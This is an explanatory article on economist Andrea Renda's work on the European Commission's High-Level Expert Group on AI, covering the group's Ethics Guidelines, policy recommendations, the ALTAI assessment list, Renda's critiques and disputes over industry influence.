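# Andrea Renda and the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI

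## What was the expert group, and what did it produce?

Andrea Renda is an economist and scholar of regulation at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. From 2018 to 2020 he was one of the 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel of outsiders that advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws. At the time, he was a senior research fellow at CEPS and headed its unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. His profile on the OECD's AI website, *Andrea Renda*, also lists a part-time professorship in digital policy at the European University Institute in Florence and a visiting professorship at the College of Europe in Bruges.

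Renda's seat matters because the EU later passed a binding law on AI, the AI Act, whose preamble cites the group's ethics guidelines and repeats their seven headings (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). Renda studies how governments should regulate, and on this panel he put his name to advice that the Commission already had when it set out to regulate AI.

### Mandate and members

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, after the member states' heads of government had asked for a European approach. The strategy aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), by the lawyer who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, gives the fullest account of why the group was set up. The reason was partly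 a market problem. Denmark, Finland, Germany and the UK had each begun their own work on AI ethics, as had several international bodies and private initiatives, and a company selling AI across the single market could not tell which principles to follow. The Commission wanted a single European set that was more practical than another list of values.

The Commission therefore asked the group to write ethics guidelines for the people who build, deploy and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. Neither document was binding. The Commission runs about 700 expert groups, Smuha notes, and is free to accept or reject their advice.

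The Commission issued a call for experts on 9 March 2018 that required a balance of gender, age and geography. It chose 52 people from 28 countries, 44% of them women. They included academics in law, philosophy and computer science, and people from companies, consumer organisations, NGOs and trade unions. The group was very large by Commission standards; a comparable group on digital change and the labour market had nine members.

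Under the Commission's general rules, a person can sit on an expert group in a personal capacity, with a duty to act independently and in the public interest, or as the representative of an interest shared by several stakeholders. Organisations can also hold seats and send someone to fill them. It is unclear from the group's own papers which of these applied to Renda. The member list in the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives his affiliation as "College of Europe Faculty & CEPS" but does not give the capacity in which he or any other member served, and Smuha does not sort the members in this way either. Two academic affiliations fit a personal appointment better than a seat belonging to CEPS, but this is an inference.

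Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish executive with posts at the packaging company Huhtamaki and the media company Sanoma, chaired the group. Its two vice-chairs each led a working group. Nozha Boujemaa, of the French computer science institute Inria, led the one on the ethics guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork, led the one on policy and investment. A member's slides on the European Parliament's website show this division but name only the chairs of the working groups. Renda's field would suggest he was in the policy group, but no document cited here, including Smuha's account, places him in either.

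The rules of procedure required the group to adopt its documents by consensus and to vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did so for the ethics guidelines, which all members, including Renda, signed. Signing meant agreeing to the document as a whole. According to a notice on its first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it.

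Smuha counts nine in-person meetings before the group adopted the guidelines. Members argued most bitterly over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and "artificial moral agents", systems that would make their own moral judgements and act on them. Some members wanted the text to treat these as risks, others thought them too speculative, and they were still arguing in the last hour of the last meeting. Smuha adds that members often did not split between industry and everyone else on the most disputed points. She ran the group's secretariat and defends its work throughout, so her judgements are an insider's, but she is the best source on its procedure.

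### The Ethics Guidelines

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments over six weeks, and published the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. It used "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with the rules that apply to it, and ethical AI respects moral principles even where no rule requires this. Trustworthy AI must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

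The group listed lawfulness first, but its Guidelines give advice only on the ethical and robust components. The group assumed that everyone involved already obeys the law. This approach came partly from the consultation. The draft had combined legal duties and ethical principles in a single component, and many commenters objected that this blurred the two. At worst, they thought, it looked like ethics washing, which means holding ethical debates to delay or avoid binding law. The group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and one result was the separate "lawful" component.

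Others complained that the Guidelines were voluntary. Smuha calls that complaint misplaced, since the Commission had asked for a non-binding text and expert groups cannot make law. This is a sound defence of the group, but it does not address the objection that the Commission should have asked for something else.

The advice comes in three layers, from abstract to concrete. At the top are four principles, which the group drew from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and from international human rights law:

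- respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system keep control over their own decisions;
- prevention of harm, to body or mind;
- fairness, both in how benefits and costs fall and in people's ability to contest a decision;
- explicability: people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

These principles can conflict. A system that predicts where crime will occur may prevent harm but intrude on autonomy. After commenters asked for help with such cases, the group added a section on trade-offs. Under that section, some rights, including human dignity, are absolute and cannot be weighed against a benefit. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the developer should not go ahead with the system in that form.

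From the principles the group derived seven requirements, down from ten in the draft. In substance, following the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they are:

1. Human agency and oversight. People can make informed decisions about a system and can step in. Oversight may mean a human who can intervene in every decision ("in the loop"), one who monitors the system as it runs ("on the loop"), or one who decides whether to use it at all ("in command").
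2. Technical robustness and safety. The system withstands attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance. The organisation protects personal data, checks the quality and integrity of its data, and controls who has access.
4. Transparency. The organisation can trace how a system reached a result and explain it in terms that suit the listener. People know when they are dealing with a machine, and know its limits.
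5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system usable by people with disabilities, and involve those whom it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being. Developers consider the effects on society, on democracy and on other living beings, including for future generations.
7. Accountability. Someone answers for the outcome, auditors can examine the system, and people whom it has harmed can get redress.

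The third layer was a list of questions that a development team could use to check each requirement. The group had doubts about releasing it. Members had planned to test the questions on real cases first, but they had only nine months for the whole document and no time for testing. They published the list as a trial version and persuaded the Commission to run a pilot.

On the day the Guidelines came out, the Commission adopted a formal communication that welcomed them and backed the seven requirements. This endorsement was significant because every commissioner's office has to agree to a communication, and expert reports rarely become the subject of one.

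### The Policy and Investment Recommendations

The group's second document, delivered on 26 June 2019, covers questions of law and money. It contains 33 recommendations in two parts. The first part concerns the areas where AI should be beneficial, and the second concerns what Europe would need to achieve those benefits. O'Sullivan, the vice-chair who led the work, lists the titles of all 33 in the slides *The Work of the European Commission HLEG-AI*.

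| Chapter | Numbers | One of its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| People and society | 1–5 | Measure and monitor the societal impact of AI |
| Private sector | 6–8 | Set up public-private partnerships for particular sectors |
| Public sector | 9–12 | Use public procurement to fund innovation and ensure trustworthy AI |
| Research | 13–16 | Increase and streamline research funding |
| Data and infrastructure | 17–20 | Support AI infrastructure across the member states |
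| Skills and education | 21–25 | Retrain the current workforce |
| Governance and regulation | 26–30 | Consider the need for new regulation |
| Funding and investment | 31–33 | Address the investment challenges of the market |

Most of the 33 recommendations are industrial policy. Nineteen cover research, infrastructure, skills, business uptake and finance, while only five fall in the chapter on regulation. The group wanted a European research roadmap, more money for basic and applied work, and a push to train, keep and attract AI researchers. Science|Business' *Commission-appointed panel publishes recommendations for artificial intelligence research* (2019) reported that the Commission was then looking for ideas on how to spend the €94.1 billion it had proposed for Horizon Europe, its next research programme. The group also wanted governments to help by buying AI that met its standards.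 The last chapter covered private capital and an investment climate that "rewards Trustworthy AI".

In the headings of its chapter on regulation, the group cautiously advised the EU to "evaluate and potentially revise" existing laws, starting with the most relevant fields, and to "consider" whether new ones were necessary. Its detailed advice was firmer. According to Smuha, the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the most worrying uses listed in the Guidelines, such as covert AI systems and the tracking of individuals. For any system that could significantly affect people's lives, it wanted the EU to consider legal duties to keep records that make decisions traceable, to allow audits, and to submit to oversight before the system goes into use. These duties would turn parts of the voluntary Guidelines into law.

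The chapter's unifying idea was a risk-based approach, in which regulation becomes stricter as harm becomes more likely or more serious. A song recommender would face few duties or none, while a system that recommends medical treatment would face many. For especially dangerous systems, the group also proposed the precautionary principle, which lets a regulator restrict something before anyone has proved that it does harm. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders sat on the group, includes both ideas in its list of fifteen highlights, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. ALLAI counts more than a hundred recommendations in all, because most of the 33 headings cover several proposals.

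ALLAI's list begins with a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals with AI, meaning systems that rate whole populations by their behaviour or character. The group was less strict on surveillance, asking governments to refrain from "disproportionate" and mass surveillance without saying what would count as proportionate. It warned that governments may be tempted to secure society with a pervasive surveillance system, but that "this would be extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) highlighted this warning on the day the recommendations came out. The group also wanted action against commercial surveillance, limits on identifying and profiling people by their biometric features, restrictions on automated lethal weapons, and no legal personality for AI systems or robots. Apart from the ban on scoring, it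 mostly did not set red lines, meaning uses to rule out altogether. It recommended that the EU define them in dialogue with stakeholders.

After these two documents, the European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year. When the mandate ended in July 2020, the group delivered the finished list of questions and a short follow-up on how to apply the recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things (networked machines and devices).

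### ALTAI, the assessment list

The pilot of the trial list ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could fill in an online survey or post comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum for people interested in AI policy. A smaller number gave long interviews. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* reports that more than 350 stakeholders took part, but does not separate organisations from individuals.

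Their criticisms concerned whether an organisation could feasibly complete the list, what it contained, how it was arranged, and how it related to existing rules. The group shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and adjectives that readers could interpret differently, and let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant. It also clearly separated legal requirements from its own recommendations, as noted on the website of the AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. This was perhaps the most useful change, because a compliance officer reading the first version could easily have confused the two.

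On 17 July 2020, the group presented the resulting questionnaire, which has seven parts, one for each requirement, and is available as a document and a web tool. Organisations use it to assess the systems they build or buy, and may drop or add questions to suit their sector. The people meant to answer it together include data scientists, legal officers, managers, procurement officers and front-line staff, according to *European Commission's High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List*, a notice on the website AI-Regulation.com.

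A company might want to rank job applicants with a tool trained on the CVs of people it hired in the past. Before starting the seven parts, the company would consider fundamental rights, including whether the tool could discriminate on grounds such as sex, age or disability. This tool clearly could, because if past managers preferred men, it may learn to rank men higher. The fifth requirement, on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, therefore deserves the most care.

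The first question there is whether the company has a strategy to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, both in the data and in the design of the algorithm. To answer it, the company has to look at who is in the old CVs and who is missing. A firm that has hired hardly anyone over 55 has little basis for trusting the tool's ranking of older applicants. The second question is whether the company tests for bias throughout the life of the system, and not only before launch. The third is how people can report a problem, and to whom. All three questions appeared, in slightly different words, in the AI HLEG's draft of December 2018.

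The final list also has questions about which definition of fairness the company chose, whether it considered others, whether it consulted the groups affected, and how it measures the result. The choice of definition can determine whether a tool counts as fair. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool shortlists 40 men and 10 women. If fairness means equal shortlisting rates, the tool fails, because the rates are 20% and 10%. But suppose also that only 80 of the men and 20 of the women were qualified, and that everyone on the shortlist was among them. The tool then shortlisted half of the qualified applicants in each group, so it passes if fairness means equal rates among qualified applicants. ALTAI does not settle which definition is right, but it makes it harder for the company to choose one without realizing it.

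Other questions under the same requirement cover accessibility, such as whether a blind applicant can use the application form with a screen reader. There are also questions about participation, which for a hiring tool would mean talking to staff representatives and perhaps applicants.

Nobody outside the company checks the answers, and no score bars it from using the tool. If it finds the gap between 20% and 10%, it can record the gap and still use the tool, unless discrimination law forbids it.

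## What did Renda argue for while he was a member?

Well before the group finished ALTAI, Renda had asked what should happen when a system fails the group's requirements. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2019) called this question the "elephant in the room" of the draft Ethics Guidelines. His report came out in February 2019, two months after the draft, so he was publicly criticising the text, point by point, while he sat on the panel that was revising it. A notice in the draft left room for this by reserving each member's position on specific points.

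The report grew out of a CEPS task force that Renda chaired. The task force met four times in 2018 and included scholars, entrepreneurs, industry experts and officials from EU and international institutions. Renda wrote "in a personal capacity", with a disclaimer that his views are not necessarily those of CEPS or of every task force member. Yet he credits many conclusions to "the CEPS Task Force" without recording how many members agreed with them. The safest reading is that the arguments are Renda's own, informed by those meetings. Of his 44 recommendations, 25 concern the draft Ethics Guidelines.

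### Three levels of principles

Renda thought the world already had enough lists of AI principles. Six of the best-known documents contained 47 principles between them, and a developer could read them all without learning which systems are legal. He wanted the group to sort its principles by how binding they are:

- Level 1, lawful AI. These principles are mandatory because they follow from EU law and the EU treaties. Developers must not set out to harm people, and must protect their safety and privacy, their dignity (including the right not to suffer discrimination), and their freedom and democratic institutions.
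- Level 2, responsible AI. These are good practices, such as human involvement, monitoring at each stage of development, and transparency. They are voluntary in general, though some sectors may need them.
- Level 3, sustainable AI. These principles reflect the EU's policy goals, which Renda took mostly from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. They include a low carbon footprint, decent work, access to education, and "doing good" in general.

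Everyone would have to meet Level 1. The EU would require the higher levels only in certain settings, especially where the system is publicly funded.

Within Level 1, Renda distinguished between harmful design and harmful effects. A system built to discriminate would be unlawful in itself. A system that discriminated unlawfully without being designed to would stay on the market, but its developer, vendor or distributor would be liable for the damage. Renda wanted to protect innovation, arguing that few companies would risk building a system if every bad outcome made it illegal. For threats to personal freedom and political opinion, however, he also counted unintended harm as a fault of design if it was inevitable or "easily foreseeable".

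Suppose a public hospital buys a tool that examines photographs of moles and flags likely skin cancers. The developer trained it mostly on pale skin, so it misses more cancers in patients with dark skin. The tool probably passes Level 1, because nobody meant it to harm or discriminate and we can assume its handling of patient data complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If the missed cancers amount to unlawful discrimination, the patients have a claim for damages. Renda wanted liability for AI not to depend on proof of fault, particularly where consumers use the product.

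At Level 2, the developer would check the original data, the cleaned data, the algorithm and the results for bias. Renda compared this to the "farm to fork" controls on food. Checking the original data should reveal that the training photographs include few dark-skinned patients. The developer would also tell the hospital what data it had used and how it had trained the tool, though it could keep the algorithm secret. A doctor would review the results, a step Renda considered essential in diagnosis.

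Level 3 applies because the hospital is a public buyer. It includes the two lower levels and adds tests for gender bias, attention to the servers' energy use, and a preference for a tool that helps dermatologists over one that replaces them. A private clinic buying the same tool would have to meet only Level 1, unless the Commission extended the stricter requirements to all of healthcare after an impact assessment.

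One weakness of the scheme is that the private clinic's supplier could skip the Level 2 checks, which are the most likely to catch the problem, and wait to be sued. Renda observed that Europe lacks the strong litigation culture that deters careless manufacturers in the United States. He used this to argue for checks before a product reaches the market, but left those checks voluntary.

### Objections to the draft

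The AI HLEG listed its ten requirements alphabetically, from accountability to transparency, to stress that all were equally important. Renda saw this as the central mistake because readers could not tell a constitutional right from a good habit. Without that distinction, he expected the EU either to enforce everything and over-regulate massively, or to enforce nothing and leave the document as "wishful thinking".

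His best example was the right to opt out. According to the draft, people should be able to refuse both direct and indirect decision-making by AI. Letting people refuse to talk to a chatbot is fairly easy, but a right to refuse indirect decisions could let a traveller ask a border officer, or a patient ask a doctor, to work without a particular piece of software. The officer's employer would then have to run two procedures and train staff in both. Renda said the group had to decide whether it intended to grant such a broad right, but he did not say that granting it would be wrong.

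He also objected to "do good", the first of the draft's five principles. The group had taken the five from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, another member of the group. Four of them came originally from medical ethics. A doctor has a duty to benefit the patient, but Renda saw no reason to put the same duty on every software company. Most AI systems exist to make money, and he argued that pursuing profit can benefit society without anyone intending it to. His example was advertising. It would be hard to defend as a service to humanity, but he did not think the EU should forbid it for that reason. He therefore thought "do good" belonged at Level 3, as something to encourage.

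This objection was partly unfair, because the group had listed "generating prosperity, value creation and wealth maximization" in the draft among the ways of doing good. A profitable and harmless product could arguably meet that test. Renda also wrongly complained that the draft omitted the Sustainable Development Goals, which the group named in its summary and again under "do good". His stronger point was that nobody could verify or enforce such a principle. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights organisation based in Washington, raised a related concern in its comments to the group, warning that different people would apply the principles differently, especially "do good". Smuha counts that principle among the most disputed points within the group.

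Renda thought the group was asking too much with "design for all". The draft called for technology usable "by anyone at any place and at any time", whereas a tool for radiologists only needs to work for radiologists. He would have kept the requirement for cases such as public services. But the group was mainly concerned with access for people of any age and people with disabilities, and some radiologists have disabilities. Renda's argument is a reason not to make every tool suitable for the general public, but a much weaker reason not to make a professional tool accessible to everyone in the profession.

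Several of his other criticisms were requests for definitions. As an economist, he was struck that the draft condemned discrimination without saying which kinds were acceptable. Economists also use the word for charging customers different prices, which can leave people better off. A theatre limited to one price might charge the €40 that a wealthy customer will pay and lose a student who would have paid €15. If it can charge each of them a different price, both can see the play. Renda asked whether an online shop that uses AI to personalise prices would be unethical under the draft, and found no answer in it. He was equally unsure whether a system whose reasoning nobody can explain would still be lawful.

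Some members of the task force considered the list of ten too long. Transparency overlapped with accountability, and robustness with safety. Renda asked the group to reduce the overlaps, rank the remaining items, and explain what would happen if a system did not meet them.

### Prohibited and borderline uses

Renda also wanted the group to name uses of AI that are incompatible with Level 1, and he gave two examples of prohibited uses. The first was lethal autonomous weapons, except where a human remains accountable for what the weapon does. He thought human control over an autonomous weapon was "almost an oxymoron", so accountability was the more credible demand. This exception narrows the ban, since a government could keep such weapons by making an officer answerable for them. The second was leaving certain life-or-death decisions entirely to an algorithm, such as a kidney exchange in which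 no person reviews the match.

A longer list covered "problematic" or "borderline" uses, including predictive policing, facial recognition, the automated removal of online content, and chatbots. The Commission would publish explanations for these uses and collect further cases from the public. Renda considered facial recognition too useful against terrorism "to be discarded all at once", but asked whether a company should be able to use it to match people with advertisers or judge their credit.

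Renda was inconsistent on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour. On page 57 he discusses it under the borderline heading, but writes that the EU should rule it out as too intrusive and discriminatory. Recommendation 7 lists it only as a borderline use, in a group that could become "a candidate for future pilot tests". A policymaker who read only the recommendations would conclude that Renda was willing to try it. The discussion on page 57 is probably the better guide to his view, because it gives reasons and the recommendation is only a summary.

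The draft contained no list of bans. It had a section on "critical concerns", including covert AI, identification without consent, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, with a note that members had not agreed on how serious these were. But in an earlier passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". On this one use of AI, government scoring, the draft was firmer than Renda's recommendation 7.

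### Why he preferred monitored self-regulation

Renda set out seven ways to promote the finished guidelines, ranging from making some principles legally binding across the EU to leaving everything to industry. The other options included an EU quality mark, compulsory impact assessments for sensitive sectors, and public contracts reserved for systems that met the higher levels. For most of the market he chose "monitored self-regulation". Companies would apply the guidelines voluntarily while the Commission monitored the services on offer, and it would consider stronger measures only if those services seemed unlikely to comply.

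He rejected mandatory standards and public certification at that stage for several reasons. If the EU fixed a standard early, companies would build their products and train their staff around it, and might be stuck with it when a better method appeared. Consultancies and technology firms were already selling tools to check for bias and certify results, and the guidelines would give them a common benchmark. It was also unclear who would bear the cost of regulation. If small firms ended up buying ready-made systems from large suppliers, the suppliers could do most of the work of making those systems ethical.

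Renda was not persuaded by the hope, common in Brussels, that AI rules would repeat the success of the GDPR, which companies outside Europe had also begun to follow. The GDPR had applied for only nine months, and he thought it was too early to know whether it would become a global standard or how it would affect European competitiveness. He thought most AI raised no serious ethical problem, and he wanted the GDPR, other broad existing laws and the Level 1 principles to remain the only strictly enforced rules.

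This position is compatible with his call for prohibitions only if existing law already forbids the uses he wanted to stop, because non-binding guidelines can only explain a ban that already exists. Renda assumed that a court could declare a system unlawful for violating Level 1, while admitting that companies would find some of its principles hard to interpret. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. It is a less certain basis for stopping a private insurer from scoring customers by their social media posts, a practice that Renda said was already widespread in Europe. A reliable ban would probably have needed new legislation.

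Renda was also vague about the monitoring. He set no deadline for it and didn't say how much non-compliance would be too much. His evidence that the market was moving in the right direction included public commitments by SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Google, Telefónica and IBM, which are a poor substitute for data on what companies do. He was stricter about products that raise ethical concerns. He argued that these should first be shown to protect users, either in randomised trials or in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. If applied seriously, this requirement would be a condition for entering the market, which is hard to describe as self-regulation.

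### What changed in the final text

The group published its final Ethics Guidelines two months after Renda's report. Some of the changes match what he had asked for.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Renda's request, February 2019 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and ethics | Combined in one component | A separate, mandatory level called "lawful AI" | "Lawful" added as a separate component |
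| "Do good" | One of five principles | Make it optional | Dropped as a principle |
| Requirements | Ten | Reduce the overlaps | Seven |
| Conflicts between principles | "No set way" to resolve them | Give guidance | Section on trade-offs added |
| Hierarchy | All requirements equal | Three levels | None |
| Prohibited uses | Concerns, no bans | A list of prohibited uses | Concerns, no bans |

The most striking match is the word "lawful", which Renda had already used. But he wanted the group to spell out what the law requires of AI developers, and the group instead separated law from ethics and left the law out of its advice. It rejected the hierarchy, which was his main idea, along with the list of prohibitions that depended on it. The group partly adopted "do good" as well, since one of the seven requirements concerns the well-being of society and the environment.

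Even a close match would not prove that Renda caused the change. The AI HLEG had 51 other members and received over 500 comments on the draft by 1 February 2019. Smuha traces both the separate "lawful" component and the section on trade-offs to requests from commenters. *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, describes the final framework as more streamlined than the draft and says the group added detail on finer points such as existing legislation and conflicts between requirements.

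The dates make it possible that Renda influenced the group. His report includes a membership figure for the AI Alliance from 4 February, so he finished it after the consultation had closed. But the group met on 14 February, 28 February and 18–19 March, and he could have made the same points there. The group could also have influenced him. He mentions an "Ethics hub" that it was then discussing, so he was drawing on its conversations as he wrote. He may have learned from colleagues that "do good" might be dropped, or he may have helped to turn them against it.

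### Talks and chapters, 2019–2020

On 2 July 2019, six days after the group delivered its Policy Recommendations, Renda spoke at a workshop in Hamburg. According to the University of Hamburg's *Professor Andrea Renda on trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2019), he said the Commission was preparing an "ambitious regulatory framework" covering data, liability and competition, and that certification of trustworthy AI would follow. He presented the final guidelines, including the lawful, ethical and robust components, and argued that legal uncertainty was holding AI back.

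This sounds different from February, when he advised against public certification and saw no need for a major revision of existing law, but the account is short and second-hand. He was also describing the Commission's plans, which doesn't show that he wanted certification himself. He had already complained about legal uncertainty in the February report, much of which he spent asking the group to be clearer about what was lawful. He still wanted a framework that the EU could test continuously and adapt quickly.

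Renda also took part in the debate on the AI Alliance forum, signing a post as both a CEPS researcher and a member of the expert group.

He wrote about the subject again in two academic handbooks. In the Cambridge chapter, *Moral Machines* (2020), he warned that competition between the United States and China was turning AI into an end in itself. He said governments were putting military and domestic security uses ahead of civilian ones that might do more for society and the environment. This argument continues the thinking behind his Level 3. The February report had also ended with a plea to treat AI as a means to a more prosperous future.

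The Oxford chapter, *Europe*, is more directly relevant to binding rules. In it, Renda wrote that the Ethics Guidelines were "paving the way for a comprehensive, risk-based policy framework". He described the EU's emphasis on ethics as partly protection for citizens and partly a competitive strategy that would raise the standards companies must meet to enter the single market. In February 2019 he had called a similar idea, AI as the new GDPR, interesting but "not necessarily compelling".

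In 2019 Renda proposed guidelines first, then a period of observation, and stronger measures only if companies fell short. By the time of the Oxford chapter, his expectations had clearly changed, and he presented a comprehensive framework as the next step. It is less certain that he had also come to prefer one, because in both Hamburg and the Oxford chapter he was mainly explaining what the EU was doing.

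## Was the group too close to industry, and was Renda?

Critics argued that companies held too many of the expert group's seats and used them to weaken its advice. Journalists also questioned Renda's independence, because Google funded his chair at the College of Europe.

### Who held the seats

In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM when the Ethics Guidelines came out in April 2019. Including lobbying associations, they counted 26, half of the group. They found only four experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives 26 business members, but out of 56. In a written answer to the European Parliament, Breton (2022), then the EU commissioner for the internal market, put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry.

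| Count | Total | Business | Business share | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 23, or 26 with associations | 44%, or 50% | Not given | 10 |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 46% | 21 | 9 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 46% | 17 | 10 |

The totals differ because some members left and the Commission replaced them from a reserve list. EUobserver does not explain its figure of 56, which probably includes everyone who served at some point. On each of these counts, business had half of the seats or slightly less.

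The European Commission had planned a smaller group, with a limit of 30 members set in its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*. EUobserver reported from internal documents that officials had at first planned to include more civil society experts and fewer from companies. Ursula Pachl, the member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the software company SAP in effect had three seats. One belonged to its own AI expert, another to DigitalEurope, a lobbying association for technology companies, and the third to the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

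Thiébault Weber, of the European Trade Union Confederation, called six civil society members "very, very low". His own organisation got in only after an affiliated union gave up its place. He also complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. The Commission had listed them in its call, but outsiders could not see how officials had applied them.

DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, defended the group in the organisation's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) as "very diverse", with members from all types of backgrounds. Breton gave a more specific defence, writing that the group had to advise on research, business and law as well as ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. That is a good reason to appoint several companies, but a weaker one for appointing almost four times as many people from industry as from civil society.

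Similar complaints have continued. *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that 55% of the 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. The campaign group also argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that large technology companies had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). In June 2026 it joined a complaint against the Commission's new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*).

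### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, has given the most detailed account of industry pressure inside the group. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining what Europe should never do with AI. They organised several workshops and produced a list that included:

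- research on autonomous weapons;
- the scoring of citizens;
- automated identification of people by facial recognition;
- AI systems that operate in disguise.

The final Guidelines do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". Metzinger said that Ala-Pietilä told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives said "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that "red lines" was taken out.

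Metzinger and Pachl both lost this argument, so they are not neutral witnesses. But they agree that the pressure came from industry, and Bonefeld-Dahl did not use two chances to contradict them. She declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta in 2019 and later did not answer EUobserver. The December 2018 draft already had a section on "critical concerns" in place of prohibitions, so the main change probably came before the public consultation, and most people who commented would not have known that a list of red lines had existed.

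Industry lost some arguments. Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, and other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that the members did not object to the wording but were angry about Google's practices. The group also decided, after a heated discussion, not to write its drafts in Google Docs. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, himself worked for a company.

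The number of business seats probably mattered less than the consensus rule. If the group had voted, 26 members out of 52 could have blocked a text but not passed one. Under consensus, a much smaller number could get their way by threatening to walk out, especially if they came from companies the Commission hoped would adopt the Guidelines voluntarily.

Metzinger complained that the final text contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles". This is an overstatement, because the group did describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. But it dropped a list that people could apply. Telling a police force to respect dignity does little to help it decide whether to scan faces in a railway station, whereas a ban on automated facial identification would have given it an answer. In June 2019, the group restored part of one item on the list by recommending a ban on mass-scale scoring.

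### The footnote on long-term risks

Metzinger lost another passage, but in this case the reported resistance came from academics. He and others had written a section on whether AI systems might one day become independent, conscious or capable of their own morality. He thought these outcomes very unlikely but believed the group should not ignore them. Klöver and Fanta reported that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The section became a footnote stating that some members considered such risks possible and many others considered them unrealistic.

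Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, had worked with Metzinger on text for the Guidelines that was also dropped. He shared Metzinger's disappointment but did not specify which passages they had written.

Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, so this episode could also count as industry influence. But many researchers without such funding doubted that conscious machines were a serious policy problem in 2019. Renda's published view was close to theirs. He wrote in his CEPS Task Force report that nothing in current AI suggested a move towards human-like awareness or general intelligence "in the immediate future". No published account records him taking either side when the group argued about the section.

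### Ethics washing

Metzinger took his complaints to the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in the week the Guidelines came out. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also rejected the group's central term, "trustworthy AI". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI would just make an untrustworthy government more effective at behaving badly. He thought talk of trustworthy AI was about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

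Yet in the same article he called the Guidelines "the best in the world on the subject". Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported that he repeated both judgements to university leaders in Paris that month. The two are compatible, because guidelines can be better than anything in the United States or China and still help companies put off binding law, which was what he meant by ethics washing.

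The best evidence of delay comes from Pachl. She and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the group's advice on regulation, and DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. Their preliminary talks were already heated when, in November 2018, the group suspended the discussion of laws because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta concluded that the pause suited DigitalEurope. The group lost months of debate about law, but it still delivered the Policy Recommendations in June 2019, in line with the Commission's original timetable of "summer 2019". The pause may have weakened the advice, as Pachl later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

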